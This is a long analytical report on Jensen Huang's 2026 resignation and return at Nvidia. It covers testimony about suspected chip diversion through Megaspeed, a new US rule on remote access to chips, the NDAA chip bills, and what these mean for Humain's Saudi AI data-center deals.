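Chips sold to a cloud company in Singapore could benefit China in two ways. Someone could ship the servers to China, perhaps through another company and with false papers. Or the servers could stay in Southeast Asia while Chinese developers use them over the internet, which was mostly legal until November 2026. Senator Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, complained about both on December 3. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) shows that he cited reports of Chinese developers using advanced American chips in Singapore,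 Malaysia and Thailand.

US investigators suspect that Megaspeed helped China obtain restricted chips. Published accounts do not specify how many chips the investigators are looking for, and neither the US government nor Nvidia has publicly shown that any Megaspeed chips entered China. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, but Jensen Huang told the House he could not recall why. Singapore's authorities have also questioned Alice Huang.

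Huang testified that she contacted him after that questioning, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia CEO says suspected Chinese spy was able to reach his devices*. He said he spoke to Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, and understood that Teter then asked the US Commerce Department what had happened. The transcript contains no evidence that the department interfered in Singapore's inquiry. The episode still reflects poorly on Nvidia, because a customer under investigation could contact the chief executive directly and the company raised her case with the department that enforces the chip rules.

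Humain and Megaspeed both run cloud businesses, but Humain needs a license for its advanced chips. Nvidia could generally sell to a Singapore company without a license unless the company had a Chinese parent, so the US government had fewer chances to set conditions on Megaspeed's purchases than it has on Humain's.

### What Huang said about smuggling

The leaders of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the House select committee on China questioned Huang under oath behind closed doors for nearly twelve hours on December 1. He testified in public before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3. The two House committees released the 253-page transcript of his closed-door testimony on December 4.

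Some headlines went much further than Huang's testimony. Tangermann (2026), in *Jensen Huang Admits Selling AI Chips to China Under Oath*, wrote that Huang had admitted that "his company had smuggled" chips into China. Huang did not admit this. Arab News' headline, *Nvidia chief admits chip smuggling to China* (2026), is more ambiguous and could mean either that smuggling happens or that Nvidia does it.

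Huang said that he had seen reports of chip smuggling and did not deny that it had occurred, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways from Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). He called it a "complex problem". But in his prepared remarks he said that, to the best of his knowledge, "Megaspeed did not divert chips to China", and that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to anyone it believed was diverting them.

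This is still a change of position. In 2025, when he was not under oath, Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". When the committees repeatedly asked whether he stood by that, he pointed to Nvidia's compliance procedures instead of answering. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang had "recanted", which slightly overstates his refusal to repeat the claim. But Nvidia can no longer use the old denial to argue that tighter controls are unnecessary.

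Two days later, Huang made the point more openly in his written testimony to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026). He said he had "come to recognize that no company alone can stop smuggling" and that Nvidia had developed a technology called Fleet Intelligence to help detect it. He was more guarded about Megaspeed than he had been in the House. He said, in the past tense, that he "did not believe" the company was diverting chips, and that he wanted to "get to the bottom of" recent reports that raised further questions.

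Huang did not know or could not recall many basic facts about Megaspeed, including how many chips Nvidia had sold to it, how much revenue they brought in, whether it had subsidiaries, and what checks Nvidia had made before selling. He said that Teter was responsible for export compliance and customer checks. Teter gave his own closed-door interview on December 2, but the committees did not include it in the release.

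The committees' Republican chairmen counted 138 answers of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know". They accused Huang of "willful blindness" in the statement accompanying the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). The counts alone are weak evidence, since lawyers routinely tell witnesses under oath not to guess. It matters more that Huang seemed to know little about one large and suspicious customer. Either he did not follow the case closely even after it had cost him his job, or he preferred not to discuss it.

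Other reports overstated his answers about security. Huang said that Alice Huang had an opportunity to reach his phone and computer unobserved in Shanghai in 2024, and that both held confidential Nvidia business information. Arab News wrote that he confirmed she "had access" to them. The Jerusalem Post was more careful, noting that his testimony does not establish that she touched the devices or saw anything on them. Nvidia now has the devices, so a forensic examination might settle the matter.

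### His contacts with the administration

Huang named Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as his two main contacts in the administration. Lutnick's department decides on chip licenses, including Humain's. Mollman reports that before October 2026 Huang had spoken to Trump a handful of times in a year, usually by phone and alone, and had met Lutnick about as often. Huang routinely deletes messages and could not recall whether he had deleted any he exchanged with either man, so investigators may find it hard to reconstruct what he asked for.

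He denied that Alice Huang had ever asked him to lobby for chip sales to China. He also denied any link between Nvidia's $25 million donation to Trump's White House ballroom and the administration's decision to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a chip from the generation before Blackwell. He said the White House had asked Nvidia for the money, but he did not know who made the request. When asked, he said that selling Blackwell chips to China would be good for America, according to the page-by-page summary in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). His return therefore put an open advocate of wider chip exports back in charge of Nvidia, with the president's public support.

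That support has limits. Trump wrote on December 3 that Congress should end its inquiries "if nothing is found", but said the next day that Huang perhaps "deserved" the rough questioning he got in the Senate. Congress has given no sign of stopping. The House Intelligence Committee will question Huang in a classified session on December 10. Lutnick is due before the Senate Banking Committee on December 17, after CBS News reported that he and a senior colleague had repeatedly blocked scrutiny of foreign companies suspected of passing Nvidia chips to China. Lutnick called the report "fake news". Democrats take control of Congress in January and will then be able to open their own investigations.

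## What Washington did after Huang resigned

On November 15, 2026, three days after Jensen Huang resigned, the Commerce Department issued a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in other countries. By early December, congressional leaders had also agreed to put three bills on chip technology into the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy law. Neither chamber seems to have voted on the final text by December 6. All four measures are aimed mainly at China, but the rule also limits whom Humain can rent its chips to, and one of the bills would have the US government track where those chips are.

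### The rule on remote access

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes much of the gap that let Chinese companies rent chips they could not buy without a license. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that its chips are going to a data center that will provide a "significant volume" of computing to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in country group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so an exporter can't avoid the rule by not asking who will use the chips.

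The threshold is 12 million points of total processing performance, the measure used in the older chip rules, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). At Nvidia's published speeds, about 220 of the B300 chips in Humain's cloud would reach it. That many chips fill 28 servers and draw about half a megawatt. This is a lot of computing for an ordinary business, but far too little to train a leading AI model in a reasonable time.

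An operator can't stay under the threshold by spreading a customer's work over several buildings, because BIS counts "linked" data centers, which share work over a network, together. The rule also covers chips already in place. If a data center starts renting more than the threshold to Chinese companies after the chips arrive, its owner or operator must apply for a license. Data centers that were already doing so have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to get one or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's claims about whether those earlier arrangements were legal could be challenged.

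Chinese companies can still rent large numbers of chips with approval from BIS, which will decide each application individually. BIS also exempted commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose what to show people in online shops and on social media.

The rule also adds a license requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt in those five countries if the exporter reports the sales. The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

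BIS also made it harder for chip factories and packaging companies to show that a customer's design is not a restricted AI chip. Finally, it formally repealed the AI diffusion rule, including its unenforced worldwide license requirement.

*After Jensen Huang's resignation, US Commerce finalises AI export rule* (Combs, 2026) appeared in The National on November 16. "Finalises" is a little too strong, because BIS issued an interim final rule and could still change it. The rule took effect on November 19, and BIS is taking public comments until January 19, 2027.

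### How the rule treats Saudi buyers

The BIS rule restores the earlier license requirements for several country groups, including D:4, the missile-technology group that includes Saudi Arabia. An ordinary sale to Humain needs a license, as it did before. BIS does not mention Saudi Arabia in its summary of the rule.

Saudi Arabia's position relative to other countries improved slightly in some ways and worsened slightly in others. A Singaporean or Japanese cloud company that wants Nvidia chips in Malaysia now needs a license there too, so it has less reason to avoid Saudi Arabia. American companies such as Amazon and xAI can still put chips in Malaysia or Brazil without a license if the exporter reports the sale, but this exemption does not cover Saudi Arabia.

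The limit on Chinese tenants is the larger change, because it applies to data centers everywhere. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) is misleading on this point. CyberScoop's summary of the article refers to data centers "in arms-embargoed nations", which would leave out Saudi Arabia. The limit depends on where the customer comes from, so a data center in Riyadh is covered if it rents enough computing to a company from Shenzhen.

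A Chinese customer could have reached the threshold by renting just under half of the GPUs that Humain's Nvidia cloud had in September 2026. In a 100 MW data center full of the same chips, about half a percent of the capacity would be enough. There seems to be no public evidence that Humain rents that much to Chinese companies, and its license may already forbid it. But the rule removes a possible source of demand for a company that has to fill 3 GW.

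Humain will also have to find out who owns its tenants. BIS expects data centers and exporters to check for direct and indirect ownership, and a Chinese group can rent through a subsidiary in Dubai or a reseller in Singapore. Checking a customer such as Amazon is easy, but checking hundreds of small cloud customers is much harder, although few of them would come near the threshold.

The Saudi government also has a stake in the checks. BIS announced that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and listed possible penalties, including import restrictions, new license requirements and a lower status in the American export system. A scandal at one Saudi data center could therefore affect every chip buyer in the kingdom.

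### The AI Overwatch Act

The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a say in chip sales to countries it regards as adversaries. The act would bar the Commerce Department from licensing chips of Blackwell quality for China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which cites a Bloomberg report. The version in the NDAA talks also covers Chinese companies' remote use of chips in other countries, so it overlaps with the November rule.

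For less advanced chips, the bill requires a review instead of a ban. Lawfare, a website on national security law, describes a January 2026 version in which these chips included Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. Commerce would first have to certify that a sale would not reduce the supply of chips to American customers. It would then send the proposed license to Congress and wait 30 days, during which Congress could block the sale by joint resolution. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, compares this to the procedure Congress has used for arms sales since 1976.

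The comparison also shows how weak the power is. The president can veto a joint resolution, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. In 2019 Congress passed resolutions to block arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but President Trump vetoed them and the Senate failed to override him.

The bill probably does not cover ordinary sales to Saudi Arabia. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws, lists China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela among the countries of concern in the House bill of December 2025. The bill would cover a company in Riyadh whose ultimate owner is Chinese, but Humain belongs to the Saudi state. The scope of the final version is less certain, because Faisal describes a 30-day review of "other advanced-chip sales" without limiting it to particular countries. The published summaries of earlier versions do limit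 it.

Saudi Arabia would not get the bill's benefits either. According to FDD Action's summary, the Senate bill would let trusted American companies export to allies faster. Congress's text of the *AI OVERWATCH Act* defines an allied country as one that was in country group A on January 1, 2026. Saudi Arabia was not in that group, and it seems the United Arab Emirates was not either, since BIS moved it there only in July. If the final text keeps that date, the UAE could retain its exemptions under the BIS rules and still not count as an ally under the law.

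### The Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act

The Chip Security Act would make Commerce require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped to any country, which would affect every Nvidia chip that goes to Saudi Arabia. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three bills, summarized the bill by saying that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged".

In one common proposal for checking a chip's location, a server at a known site sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within ten milliseconds, the chip is no more than about 1,000 kilometers away. A server in Riyadh could therefore confirm that a chip had not moved to Beijing, but not who was using it. Inventory monitoring is simpler and might involve little more than recording serial numbers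 and counting the chips regularly.

Nvidia and the companies that build its servers would do most of the work, but Humain would have to leave the software running or admit the people counting the processors. Humain may have to run tracking software even if the bill fails. On November 30 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which Faisal reports can track processors for US government audits.

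The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of advanced chipmaking equipment from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give partner countries 150 days to bring their own export controls into line. An earlier version would have banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but negotiators softened the ban to a requirement for American permission.

The MATCH Act matters a lot to ASML, which expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China. The bill would not affect a Saudi order, because Humain does not make chips or buy chipmaking machines.

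### Where the bills stood on December 6

By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the NDAA (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Leaders of both chambers then had to agree on one text. They had decided to include all three bills, but needed the consent of Tim Scott, whose Banking Committee handles export controls in the Senate.

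Scott endorsed the chip measures for the defense bill on December 3. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes a Politico report that this was the first time he had signaled support. Bloomberg expected the combined NDAA text to come out as soon as that week. There seems to be no report of its release by December 6, so the House and Senate still had to vote on it and the president had to sign it.

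The NDAA itself is very likely to become law, since Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. The chip bills are a little less certain. The version of the NDAA that the Senate passed in 2025 included the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling to China. Negotiators dropped the act from the final law after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it.

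### The reaction in Congress, the White House and industry

In the week Huang resigned, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, urged Congress to pass the three bills. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House select committee on China, called for chip controls in the NDAA. Hancock reported both appeals and wrote that the upheaval had given lawmakers "fresh ammunition". Moolenaar had supported such controls before the resignation and was already a cosponsor of the AI Overwatch Act when it passed a House committee, according to the House Select Committee on China's *House Committee Passes Legislation Protecting American Technology*.

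Some members of Congress are as interested in the Commerce Department as in Nvidia. House Democrats asked for records of the Megaspeed investigation to see whether officials had mishandled it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). The Senate Banking Committee authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on December 17. Senators also raised the possibility of subpoenas for Nvidia's directors, according to Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

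The administration responded mainly with its own rule, promising in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) to keep promoting "the global adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes" while closing the gap. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's official name for AI.) The White House does not seem to have announced whether Trump supports the three bills. He evidently did not see tighter controls as a reason to keep Huang away, since Combs reported that, the day after BIS released the rule, Trump said the push for Huang's return was not "a bad idea."

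By late September, Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the NDAA's chip provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). The campaign against those provisions continued in public after Huang resigned. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026), a column by a former Republican congressman, called for a defense law without provisions that would harm the American chip industry.

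Nvidia then changed its position. At the Senate hearing on December 3, Jim Banks, the Republican behind the Senate's AI Overwatch Act, complained that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists against his earlier bill, "and now you're saying you're for it?" Huang could not recall the comment Banks was asking about. Opposing the bills would have been awkward at that point, since Huang also told Scott at the hearing that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

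### One shipment under each set of rules

Humain plans to install about 6,000 Vera Rubin GPUs, or some 83 racks, in its own cloud in July or August 2027. Commerce approved Humain's first order 190 days after it was announced. If the exporter applies for a license on January 4 and the review takes as long, the license would arrive on July 13. That would be just in time, provided the racks and the building are ready.

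The November rule adds some questions to the application, so the exporter has to ask who will rent the chips and Humain has to trace the owners of its larger tenants. At the performance Nvidia has advertised for Vera Rubin, about 60 of the 6,000 GPUs, less than one rack, would reach the threshold for Chinese customers. If Humain has no such customers, the answers might take a few days to prepare, and officials can consider them during a review they have to carry out anyway. If it does, a dispute between agencies over one tenant could easily delay the whole shipment.

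The AI Overwatch Act would not delay the license as long as the final text covers only countries of concern. If Congress extended the 30-day review to all advanced chips, the license would come on August 12 instead, still within Humain's window but with hardly any time to install the racks.

The effect of the Chip Security Act depends on when Commerce writes its requirements. The Senate bill that Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 gave the department 180 days. If the final law keeps that period and Trump signs it around December 20, the requirements would be due in mid-June. Humain's chips would ship after that date and need tracking or monitoring, but the 15,000 Vera Rubin GPUs for its unnamed American customer, targeted for June, might arrive just before it.

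| Rules in force | Added step for Humain's 6,000 GPUs | Possible extra delay |
|---|---|---|
| Rules before November 19, 2026 | None; the shipment already needs a license | None; license on July 13, 2027 in this example |
| November rule | Exporter and Humain check the owners of large tenants | Days; possibly months if Chinese companies would use more than about 60 GPUs |
| AI Overwatch Act | Probably none | Probably none; 30 days if the final text covers all countries |
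| Chip Security Act | Location tracking or inventory monitoring | None if Nvidia's existing software qualifies; otherwise unknown |
| MATCH Act | None | None |

The ordinary license review takes far longer than any step these measures would normally add. The executive branch controls that review, and Hancock points out that Congress has little direct power over it. Commerce could approve the shipment in two months even if all three bills were in force, and it could leave the application unanswered for a year if none of them were. Humain may also need a larger allowance before it can import these chips, and the administration decides that too.

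Gulf governments therefore worry more about whether officials will approve exports than about new laws, according to Hancock. Under threat of subpoena, Lutnick has to defend his department's record on smuggling, and its officials may well take longer to review large foreign orders as a result. No public sign had emerged by December 6 that they had slowed or refused a Saudi application, but licensing information is confidential, and three weeks is too short to tell whether they will.

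### How much of this the scandal caused

The three bills were well on their way before the first New York Times report on October 29.

Members of the House introduced the AI Overwatch Act on December 18, 2025, and Banks and Warren introduced the Senate version on April 30, 2026. Mast's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, dated June 28, proposed adding the text to the House's NDAA. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that by mid-July lawmakers were moving all three bills into the NDAA and Beijing was already denouncing them as a threat to global supply chains. All of this happened before the scandal, so the scandal cannot have caused it.

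The scandal may have saved the bills from being dropped at the end, as the GAIN AI Act was. Nvidia was lobbying against them in September and had stopped opposing at least one of them in public by December. With its chief executive testifying under oath, the company was in a poor position to ask Congress for favors. Scott's late endorsement fits this explanation, although he has not publicly given the scandal as his reason. He approved the bills shortly before the Senate hearing began, so Huang's answers there did not persuade him, though the House interview two days earlier may have.

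The origin of the November rule is less clear. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls it the first policy response to the scandal. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the law firm Wiley calls the rule "long-awaited", which suggests that officials had been working on it for some time. Neither the government nor the press seems to have published a drafting date.

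The rule itself gives some reason to side with Wiley. It amends ten parts of the export regulations, and BIS released it only 17 days after the first Times report. Agencies rarely write and clear a rule that long so quickly. Parts of it were also old ideas. In May 2025 the administration had promised to repeal the diffusion rule, and that July Bloomberg reported on a draft rule to restrict AI chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand.

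The timing looks more like a response. BIS released the rule on a Sunday, three days after Huang resigned, and, unusually, announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. Commerce normally writes its own export rules. The White House may have wanted quick action from officials with no part in the Megaspeed case, or Commerce may have wanted others to share industry's blame. Some of the content may also have been added late, since Morrison Foerster found that the rule included changes few had expected. Singapore, where Megaspeed is based, was not in the 2025 draft that Bloomberg described.

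## What the change at Nvidia means for its Saudi agreements

On November 18, 2026, six days after Jensen Huang resigned, Hancock argued in Fortune that Gulf countries would be vulnerable to any dramatic change in Nvidia's strategy. Huang was back in charge five days later. By December 6 there seemed to be no public report that Nvidia or Humain had delayed, reduced or canceled any Saudi agreement because of the upheaval.

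### What the analysts expected

Hancock's argument starts from the size of the Gulf's plans. Abu Dhabi plans a 5 GW AI campus, including a 1 GW cluster called Stargate UAE that will use Nvidia's GB300 chips, and Saudi Arabia's Humain has a series of deals with Nvidia. These plans are good evidence that both countries depend on Nvidia, but not that Nvidia's strategy was about to change. On that question Hancock turned to two analysts, and neither expected the existing deals to collapse.

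Mohammed Soliman, the Middle East Institute fellow who supports the Gulf sales, called the relationship with Nvidia "pretty solid and institutional". He thought the deals with Humain and G42 rested on agreements between governments, so their overall direction would stay the same. He still expected them to lose momentum, because "losing him as the main driver takes something off the table".

Soliman's point about governments applies more to export licenses than to chip deliveries. Humain and Nvidia announced their partnership in May 2025, six months before the American and Saudi governments concluded their AI agreement. That agreement helped Humain get its export allowance, but it probably doesn't oblige Nvidia, a private company, to deliver a set number of chips by a set date.

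Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, thought Nvidia would become more cautious. He called Huang "the public face of Nvidia's sovereign AI pitch" and said Huang's relationships with Gulf leaders would be hard to replace quickly. He assumed that Nvidia would honor its existing contracts, probably with more attention to compliance and end-use checks, but would "make fewer splashy announcements of new deals".

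Humain's existing contracts probably cover less than they seem to. The 18,000 GB300s and the 6,000 HGX B300s are probably on order, but the 21,000 Vera Rubin chips, over three-quarters of the October 2026 plan, still needed final agreements three weeks before Huang left. Fewer announcements would do Humain little harm, since the biggest one so far, for up to 600,000 chips, did not commit anyone to buy them.

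*How Jensen Huang's exit could reshape the AI power game* (Cabral, The National, November 19, 2026) reported that analysts thought AI diplomacy might become tricky without Huang. *Nvidia's CEO Transition Puts Gulf Deals and China Strategy in Focus* (EconoTimes, 2026) summarizes their views. Irina Tsukerman, a geopolitical analyst, warned that a change of leader might slow negotiations over Gulf computing facilities and make it harder to talk to Washington about access to advanced processors. Linda Sui, who founded the research firm Smart Analytics Global, expected existing partnerships to remain largely intact but thought Nvidia might lose momentum in expanding its influence abroad. EconoTimes notes that The National did not identify any project whose schedule or commitments had changed.

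The four analysts broadly agree that a change of leader threatened new deals more than existing ones. On the day Huang resigned, Al-Monitor's *What does Nvidia CEO’s resignation mean for the Middle East’s AI buildout?* (2026) gave a more general warning that the fallout "could have significant consequences" for the region. But the forecasts treated Huang's departure as lasting. According to a photo caption in Cabral's article, analysts thought he was unlikely to return, but he was back four days later.

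### What Huang did for the Saudi deals

Huang announced Nvidia's partnership with Humain on stage at the Saudi-US Investment Forum in Riyadh on May 13, 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, AMD and Amazon to cash in on Saudi Arabia’s AI hub* (2025). President Trump, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Lisa Su of AMD and Elon Musk also attended. Fortune reported that Trump wanted another $400 billion of Saudi investment in the United States on top of the $600 billion the crown prince had already promised. The Americans could offer chips in return.

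*Nvidia in the Gulf* (Powers, 2026) describes Trump's approach to chip exports as more transactional than Biden's, which relied on detailed controls. If officials settle exports deal by deal, a chief executive who can talk directly to both leaders has an advantage over one who must apply and wait.

The crown prince's visit to Washington in November 2025 gave Huang several more chances to publicize Humain. He attended the White House state dinner and was among a small group of American technology executives invited to meet the crown prince. The next day he joined Trump, Musk and the crown prince at another investment forum. Kahn reports that on Nvidia's earnings call that day, Huang named Humain three times while discussing customers such as Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI. Humain was six months old, and its first announced shipment of Nvidia chips was still almost six weeks away, so its purchases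 can hardly explain the mentions. The publicity was valuable to a new company that had to persuade tenants and lenders to take it seriously.

Huang was also the main salesman for "sovereign AI", the idea that a country should own the computers and AI models it depends on instead of renting them from foreign companies. At a government summit in Dubai in February 2024, he argued that a country's data contains its language, culture and history, and that the country should not let others turn that data into AI. Nvidia has an interest in this argument because governments can pay with public money and, unlike Amazon and Google, few of them design their own AI chips.

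A government that buys Nvidia chips gains only limited independence, because it still needs Nvidia for the next generation and Washington for the license. The argument that Saudi Arabia should own its AI also applies to only part of Humain's business. It fits Allam, the Arabic model, and the software that the Ministry of Commerce runs on Humain's cloud well. But about 15,000 of the 27,000 chips in the October 2026 plan are for an American customer, and the largest project with a named tenant is for xAI. These customers want power and a building, so their demand doesn't depend on that argument.

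Futuriom's *NVIDIA & AMD Score AI Hub Deals in Saudi Arabia* (2025) suggested that Huang had a political reason to promote the Saudi deals, because tariffs and limits on sales to China made Nvidia vulnerable to Trump's policies, and deals in the Gulf would help him stay on good terms with the administration. Any successor would have had the same incentive, but would have needed time to build the relationships.

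### Who decides what Saudi Arabia gets

A new leader at Nvidia could affect Saudi deals in several ways, and contracts protect Humain against only some of them.

| Route | What mainly decides it | What a new chief executive could change |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation of scarce chips | Contract for signed orders; a person for the rest | Humain's place in the queue for Vera Rubin chips |
| Price and credit terms | Contract for signed orders; company policy for later ones | Terms for future orders |
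| Investment in customers | A person, with the board's approval | Money for some of Humain's possible tenants |
| Compliance checks | Policy, set by Washington and Nvidia's board | How far Nvidia goes beyond the legal minimum |
| Lobbying in Washington | A person | Access to the president and the commerce secretary |

#### Allocation

When Nvidia is short of chips, it has to choose which customers to supply first. An order contract normally limits that choice by setting a quantity and a delivery period. Humain has no such protection for chips it has announced but not ordered.

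Nvidia's general policy, as Huang described it to investors in February 2024, is to try to allocate chips fairly and to avoid sending them to data centers that are not ready. Personal appeals may still help. Larry Ellison, Oracle's co-founder, said later that year that he and Musk had begged Huang for more GPUs over dinner.

Analysts thought Humain's connections would put it ahead of other buyers. The day after the Riyadh announcement, Dan Ives of the investment firm Wedbush said the deal put Saudi Arabia at "the front of the line" (Rogelberg, 2025, *Nvidia’s huge deal with AI startup Humain*). A year and a half later, there is no public sign of the 18,000 GB300s in that deal. Under a policy of supplying data centers that are ready, Humain's slow construction threatens its place in the queue more than a change of chief executive does.

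Humain is also a small customer. At the $27,000 to $39,000 per chip implied by its GPU loan, all 27,000 chips in the October plan would cost roughly $0.7 billion to $1.1 billion. The true price is probably higher, because Vera Rubin chips are newer, but even at twice that price the plan would equal only about 2% of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-center sales for a single quarter. Futuriom made the same point in 2025, calling Humain "another job among many". Nvidia would free very few chips for other customers by cutting Humain's share, but it would also lose little money by making Humain wait.

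Vera Rubin chips may be less scarce by the time Humain needs them. Nvidia's supply commitments, mostly promises to buy parts and manufacturing capacity, have risen from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Vera Rubin racks are already shipping to five cloud companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nebius (the possible tenant at Oxagon).

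Nvidia also has a commercial reason to keep supplying companies like Humain. Its sales to AI clouds, industry and other businesses nearly tripled in a year to $47.5 billion, while the figures imply that its sales to hyperscalers grew by about 70%. The smaller customers make Nvidia less dependent on hyperscalers that are developing their own chips, and any chief executive would want sales to them to keep growing.

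#### Compliance

The U.S. government sets minimum compliance requirements through its export rules and the conditions in each license. A chief executive can add to those requirements but cannot remove them.

Nvidia announced its new board committee on export controls on November 17, while Huang was out of the job. EconoTimes reports that the company's trade compliance and national security teams were to report to the committee, with Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, supervising their daily work. The committee remained in place after Huang returned. Winter-Levy was therefore right to expect more compliance work, even though the leadership change on which he based his forecast lasted only eleven days.

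Humain may face closer questions than many buyers. Kahn reported in 2025 that some national security experts were worried about Saudi Arabia's defense technology agreements with China. Saudi companies, including Aramco, had also spoken openly about using models from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. Aramco has since bought 49% of Humain. Running a Chinese model in Riyadh does not in itself give China access to chips, because anyone can download DeepSeek's models and run them without the company's help. But compliance officers are still likely to ask about it after the Megaspeed case.

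G42's experience suggests that such questions can take a long time to resolve. Microsoft's April 2024 investment in G42 was supposed to settle American concerns about G42's links to China, but both companies then complained that the Commerce Department was still slow to approve Nvidia chips. If Nvidia adds its own review before applying for a license, that time will be added to the government's.

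#### Lobbying

Huang's absence could have hurt Humain most in lobbying, which depends more on the individual than any of the other routes do. He could call the president and the commerce secretary, and nobody else at Nvidia was known to have the same access.

Huang's access to the president sometimes achieved little in Saudi Arabia. Nvidia and AMD said in Riyadh in May 2025 that they had permission to ship thousands of chips to the country, SiliconANGLE reported. Huang had stood on the same stage as the president, but he still waited half a year for the Commerce Department to approve sales to Humain. The approval might have taken even longer without him, but nobody outside the administration can tell.

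Huang's return gave Nvidia back its best-connected lobbyist, but under much closer scrutiny. After Huang resigned, the senior Democrats on the Senate Finance Committee and the House Ways and Means Committee opened an investigation into the administration's recent dealings with Nvidia, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*. Their party will control Congress from January. A committee could now examine a private call from Huang about a Saudi license, so he and the officials he calls have reason to be careful. Tsukerman's warning about harder talks in Washington may prove right even with Huang in charge.

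### Kress and Nvidia's money

Kress had a reputation for caution before she took over. Reuters' *Nvidia CFO Colette Kress Named Interim CEO After Challenging Huang* (2026) describes her as the one executive willing to check Huang's enormous and often risky ambitions. Two unnamed people told Reuters that she pushed back as he committed Nvidia to multibillion-dollar AI investments. Nvidia eventually cut its planned support for an OpenAI data center project in Ohio from $250 billion to $120 billion.

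Under these plans, Nvidia would use its own financial strength to support its customers. A chipmaker can do this by buying shares in a customer, lending it money, guaranteeing its debts, or promising to rent computing power that the customer cannot sell. In 2025, for example, Nvidia agreed to buy unsold capacity from CoreWeave, an American cloud company, in a $6.3 billion deal. Such support lets customers build more and buy more chips. But if demand falls, Nvidia loses sales and has to honor its guarantees at the same time.

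No public Saudi deal seems to depend directly on Nvidia's money in this way. The loan for Humain's next GPUs comes from the National Infrastructure Fund, and Nexithon Technologies reports that Yasir Al-Rumayyan, the governor of PIF, was present when Humain signed it. Aramco is supplying another $2.6 billion in cash. A cautious finance chief would see a customer that pays with Saudi state money as much less risky than a startup that needs Nvidia's guarantee. Kress's resistance to the Ohio plan therefore gives little reason to think she would have opposed sales to Humain. She was also Nvidia's chief financial officer throughout its earlier dealings with Humain, and there is no public sign that she objected.

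Humain's tenants are more exposed. xAI, Nebius and Together AI, which plans 250 MW with Humain, have all taken investment from Nvidia. If Nvidia became less generous, some of them might have less money for data centers in Saudi Arabia. Banks and investors could also become more careful if they thought Nvidia was less likely to rescue a customer in trouble.

Some sign of this appeared in November. Six days after the resignation, Patience (2026) wrote in *No Leather Jacket Required* that neoclouds Nvidia had helped finance were finding it harder to raise money, and described a tough week for one of them, Nscale. He did not link the problem to Saudi Arabia. Any effect there would come through companies like Nebius, which has only a preliminary agreement for up to 50 MW at Oxagon. Losing that agreement could also make it harder to get a state loan for the site.

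Humain might want Nvidia's financial help later, because its 3 GW target would require roughly $15 billion a year from 2027. Nvidia could afford to contribute, having returned $28.1 billion to its shareholders in the quarter to October. Huang, Kress and the board would decide whether to do so, and Kress is again the chief financial officer under a chief executive who likes large bets. The prospects for such funding are now almost what they were in October, except that Huang has a separate board chair to persuade.

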